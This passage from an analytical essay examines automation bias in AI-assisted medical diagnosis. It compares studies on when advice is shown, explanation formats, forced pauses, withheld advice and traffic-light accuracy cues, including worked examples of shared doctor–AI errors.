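The physicians also seem to have resisted good advice. After they had seen the AI's advice, their first choice was right for only about a third of the images, far below the AI's own accuracy. The right diagnosis was among their three choices about 60% of the time, so they may often have listed the AI's suggestion below their own. This looks more like general caution than an ability to recognise errors. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether physicians are vulnerable to persuasive explanations.

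### Advice before or after a first judgment

In both experiments, a randomly chosen half of the participants diagnosed each image alone and then again with the AI's advice. The other half saw the advice from the start, then reconsidered their answer after the advice disappeared. Xu and colleagues report in their abstract that seeing the advice first led to worse outcomes when the AI was wrong, for both lay people and physicians.

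The detailed results are less clear. Final accuracy was almost the same whether people diagnosed before or after seeing the advice. Lay people who diagnosed first scored 0.5 points higher (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 2.6), and physicians who diagnosed first scored 2.0 points lower (−9.1 to 5.0). These figures combine right and wrong advice, so they could hide a difference in the cases where the AI was wrong. The conditions also differed, because only those who diagnosed first could still see the advice when they gave their final answers.

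The evidence for greater deference comes mainly from the share of people classed as deferential. Among lay people, that share was on average 8.4 percentage points higher when the advice came first, but the differences weren't statistically significant after adjustment. Columbia DBMI quotes Xu as saying that written explanations shown first produced "particularly strong deference" among physicians. The difference for physicians shown those explanations was 19.0 points, but it wasn't significant after adjustment either. When physicians saw only the diagnosis, the order made almost no difference after adjustment. These comparisons are fairer than the one between physicians and students because people were randomly assigned to an order, so the two groups should have been about equally skilled.

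Other experiments haven't found a large advantage for diagnosing first. In Pesapane's mammography experiment, radiologists followed wrong advice about equally often whether they saw it before or after making their own assessment. In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians did at least as well when they saw the AI's analysis first, although the order also changed what the AI produced.

A recorded first judgment could plausibly still limit deference, since it gives the clinician an answer to compare with the advice. But it also gives the clinician a position to defend, and changing it means admitting a mistake. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which suggestions improved physicians' accuracy if they came before the physicians had formed a hypothesis, but helped very little afterwards.

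Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on whether the doctor or the AI is right more often when they disagree. In the earlier example with shared blind spots, only the doctor was wrong about 10 patients and only the AI was wrong about 5. A doctor who follows 80% of conflicting advice corrects 8 errors and makes 4 new ones. If recording a first judgment lowers that to 40%, the doctor corrects 4 errors and makes 2 new ones, so the net benefit falls from 4 patients to 2. If the doctor were more accurate than the AI, following less of its conflicting advice would help. Recording a first judgment helps in both situations only if it makes the doctor better at telling right advice from wrong.

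Having doctors record their judgment before they see the AI's advice does little to prevent false confirmation, where the AI agrees with a doctor's mistake, because matching advice leaves the doctor with no conflict to resolve. But the record lets a hospital count how often the doctor and the AI make the same error.

The software's response after the doctor has committed to a diagnosis could matter more. Xu and colleagues suggest giving clinicians a short rationale in routine cases and more detailed evidence when their diagnosis differs from the AI's. Like Kempt and Nagel's rule of disagreement, this would give the least scrutiny to mistakes that the clinician and the AI share. Zewe describes another option, in which the AI points out other conditions to consider after the user gives a diagnosis. This could help catch false confirmations if the AI did it even when it agreed with the user,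 but the skin experiments didn't test it.

### When explanations help

Explanations are supposed to let clinicians check the AI's advice, but experiments have produced mixed results on whether they do. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital clinicians in the United States to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. The researchers built systematic biases into some of the AI models, such as always predicting pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Advice from the biased models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the advice came with images highlighting the parts of the X-ray that influenced the model, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the 2.3-point improvement was not statistically significant.

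In Pesapane's experiment, by contrast, explanations roughly halved automation bias among the six radiologists. These results may conflict less than they seem to. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment ran from −2.7 to 7.2 points, which includes the improvement of about 5.7 points that would have halved the harm. Pesapane's estimate is also very uncertain, because one or two radiologists who read explanations carefully could account for much of the reduction.

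If the difference is real, the users' expertise may explain some of it. Breast radiologists know what a suspicious area on a mammogram looks like, so they can judge whether the AI's reasons fit the image. Hospital clinicians who don't specialise in X-rays may find it harder to see that a highlighted area is unrelated to pneumonia.

The way researchers create the errors could also affect whether clinicians notice them. Pesapane and colleagues changed some recommendations by one BI-RADS category. If the accompanying explanations still described the original finding, the mismatch could have revealed the errors. In ordinary use, when the software is wrong, its explanation usually supports the same wrong conclusion, as GPT-4V's did for the moles. An explanation can help a clinician catch errors only if it is less convincing when the advice is wrong.

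#### A list or a line of reasoning

Spitzer and colleagues compared three formats for advice from GPT-4. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 short cases with scans. Some radiologists saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, some saw five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, each with a short justification, and some saw one diagnosis with a step-by-step account of the reasoning behind it. A control group received no advice.

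| | Single diagnosis | Five diagnoses | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's diagnosis was right (first on the list, for five diagnoses) | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over the control group | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| Radiologists gave the AI's diagnosis when it was right | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Radiologists gave the AI's diagnosis when it was wrong | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

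The ranges depend on whether the AI's explanation was accurate. Of the three gains, only the one for step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues argue that this format helped radiologists assess the advice and override errors. That is true compared with the list, but radiologists who saw only a single diagnosis rejected wrong advice about as often. Radiologists shown step-by-step reasoning did better than those shown a single diagnosis because they more often ended up with the AI's diagnosis when it was right.

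The AI was also more accurate when it gave step-by-step reasoning, getting one more of the 20 cases right than when it gave a single diagnosis. That case could account for a substantial part of the 7.2-point difference between the two groups of radiologists. Step-by-step reasoning kept its advantage when the researchers adjusted for whether the advice was right, but it had no significant advantage when they compared only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong. They point out that this comparison leaves out the cases where the AI's support made the most difference.

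The result for the list is more surprising, because listing several possible diagnoses is a standard way to avoid settling on one too soon. In three of the seven cases where the AI's first suggestion was wrong, the right diagnosis was lower on the list, but radiologists still tended to give the first one. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, which discourages people from thinking of anything else. The wrong first suggestions may also have been especially tempting, since the formats failed on different cases and some radiologists would have made the same mistakes unaided. The proposal to have AI point out other conditions may have the same problem, because a clinician can read a list of alternatives and still choose the first one.

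#### Explanations that support a shared mistake

Some explanations do help specialists. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists averaged 82.7% accuracy with explanations and 79.9% when they saw only the AI's predictions. The improvement was statistically significant, though 20 of the 76 did worse with explanations.

In an earlier experiment, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), explanations increased dermatologists' trust in the AI and confidence in their diagnoses. According to Xu and colleagues, the explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over the AI's predictions alone. Greater confidence without greater accuracy is a particular concern in a false confirmation, where the doctor is already too sure.

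An explanation could help a careful reader notice when an AI has agreed with their wrong diagnosis, because the reader might find a flaw in it. But people seldom look for faults in the reasons for a conclusion that already seems right. Xu and colleagues think physicians are protected because they use an explanation to check an existing hypothesis against their own knowledge. If the hypothesis is wrong and the explanation supports it, the same habit could make matters worse.

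Their results on confidence are more encouraging. The correlation between physicians' confidence and their accuracy was 0.08 without AI and 0.49 with written explanations. A physician who is less confident about a wrong diagnosis may be more willing to order another test. But only about a quarter of the physicians saw the written explanations, and Xu and colleagues didn't report the correlation separately for diagnoses where the AI and physician agreed.

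### Forced thinking and withheld advice

Even a good explanation doesn't help someone who doesn't read it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested displays designed to make people think about the problem before accepting the AI's answer. The 199 participants, who were not clinicians, chose which ingredients to replace in meals to reduce carbohydrates. Some had to choose before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to click to request it, and some had to wait for it.

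Taken together, these displays reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than showing the suggestion with an explanation did. However, participants gave the worst ratings to the displays that reduced over-reliance the most. The benefit was greater for people who generally enjoy effortful thinking. In a hospital, the staff who most need these displays might therefore benefit least from them, or try to avoid them.

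A forced pause can occur whether or not the AI agrees with the clinician, so it could help when the AI confirms a wrong diagnosis. But it only provides time to think, and a doctor who has overlooked a symptom may spend ten extra seconds going over the same evidence. A prompt to name a finding that doesn't fit the diagnosis would give the doctor something specific to do, as in Mamede and colleagues' practice sessions. If the AI's output is shown only on request, confident doctors may never ask for it. They would avoid false reassurance from the AI but also miss its corrections.

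The software can also withhold advice that is likely to mislead. Wang and colleagues (2023) examined this in *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias*. Forty clinicians looked for tears of the anterior cruciate ligament on 200 knee MRI scans. The AI raised their average accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%, but automation bias was involved in nearly half of the remaining errors.

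The researchers then modelled when the AI's output was more likely to mislead a clinician than to correct one. They proposed hiding the advice only in those cases, and estimated that this would reduce automation bias by 41.7%. The figure is a projection from decisions the clinicians had already made. Clinicians who knew that the software hid doubtful advice might trust the remaining advice more and be less likely to notice its errors.

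The display would also have to show when the AI was withholding advice. Otherwise, clinicians could take an empty screen to mean "no tear found" when the AI was unsure. The mammogram readers in the eye-tracking study missed many cancers that the software had left unmarked. A message saying that the AI had no reliable answer would avoid this confusion about empty screens and might also prompt a closer look.

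Withholding advice could prevent some false confirmations from making a doctor overconfident. If the doctor and the AI both miss the same tear, hiding the AI's opinion removes the reassurance, though it doesn't supply the right diagnosis. The method also depends on knowing which outputs are doubtful. If a wrong output looks reliable, the software would still show it, and a doctor who made the same mistake would still see agreement.

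### Accuracy cues and a traffic light

Software can label doubtful advice instead of hiding it. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Their earlier trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, had shown that planted errors could mislead trained physicians. In the new trial, 72 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. According to ClinicalTrialsFinder's copy of the trial's registration, all participants needed at least 10 hours of training in using a language model, including hands-on practice.

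The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, which the researchers intended as a realistic starting point for trust. For this group, each recommendation also had its own accuracy score and a red, amber or green light. The researchers obtained these ratings by averaging the judgments of three language models from different families.

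Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the cues made no difference in the three cases with sound advice, the gain in the other three was about 15 points. But the abstract gives only the overall difference, so some of the gain might have come from physicians following sound advice more often.

Qazi and colleagues describe the cues as a nudge, meaning a change in presentation that steers people without restricting their choices. A nudge against automation bias would work by making physicians check the advice more carefully. The traffic light may have done this, but it also gave them information the control group didn't have, in effect a review of each recommendation by three other models. Physicians could have scored higher just by distrusting any recommendation with a red light, without checking it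 themselves, which would have shifted their automation bias from ChatGPT to the light.

A trial could separate these effects by adding two groups. One group could see only ChatGPT's general accuracy, which isn't specific to the case at hand, and the other could see a plain reminder to check each recommendation. If the traffic light helped much more than either, its information probably mattered more than the prompt to be careful. Researchers could also make the light wrong in a few cases. Physicians who checked for themselves would sometimes notice the error, while those who relied on the light would accept it.

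The distinction matters even to a hospital that only wants better diagnoses, because the information could be much worse in practice. In the trial, the researchers planted the errors, so the other models had no particular reason to share them. ChatGPT's natural mistakes may come from misleading cases or gaps in the medical literature that also affect the other models, so the light might be green even when ChatGPT is wrong.

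The traffic light is nevertheless better suited to catching false confirmation than most of the other methods, because it can turn red when the doctor and the AI agree. In the earlier example with shared blind spots, they agreed on 85 patients and were both wrong about 10 of them. Suppose a light with only red and green wrongly turns red for 5 of the 75 patients they diagnosed correctly. How much the light helps then depends on how many of the 10 shared errors the other models catch.

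| Agreed diagnoses | Other models catch 6 of the 10 errors | Other models catch 1 of the 10 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Red lights that indicate a real error | 6 of 11 (55%) | 1 of 6 (17%) |
| Green lights on a wrong diagnosis | 4 of 74 (5%) | 9 of 79 (11%) |

Without the light, 12% of the agreed diagnoses are wrong. If the other models catch six of the errors, a red light is a strong reason to reconsider, and a green one justifies some extra confidence. If they catch only one, a green light is almost no evidence that the diagnosis is right, yet a doctor who is wrong now appears to have the support of four AI systems. Before installing such a light, a hospital would need to test it on cases that its doctors and its main AI system had both got wrong.
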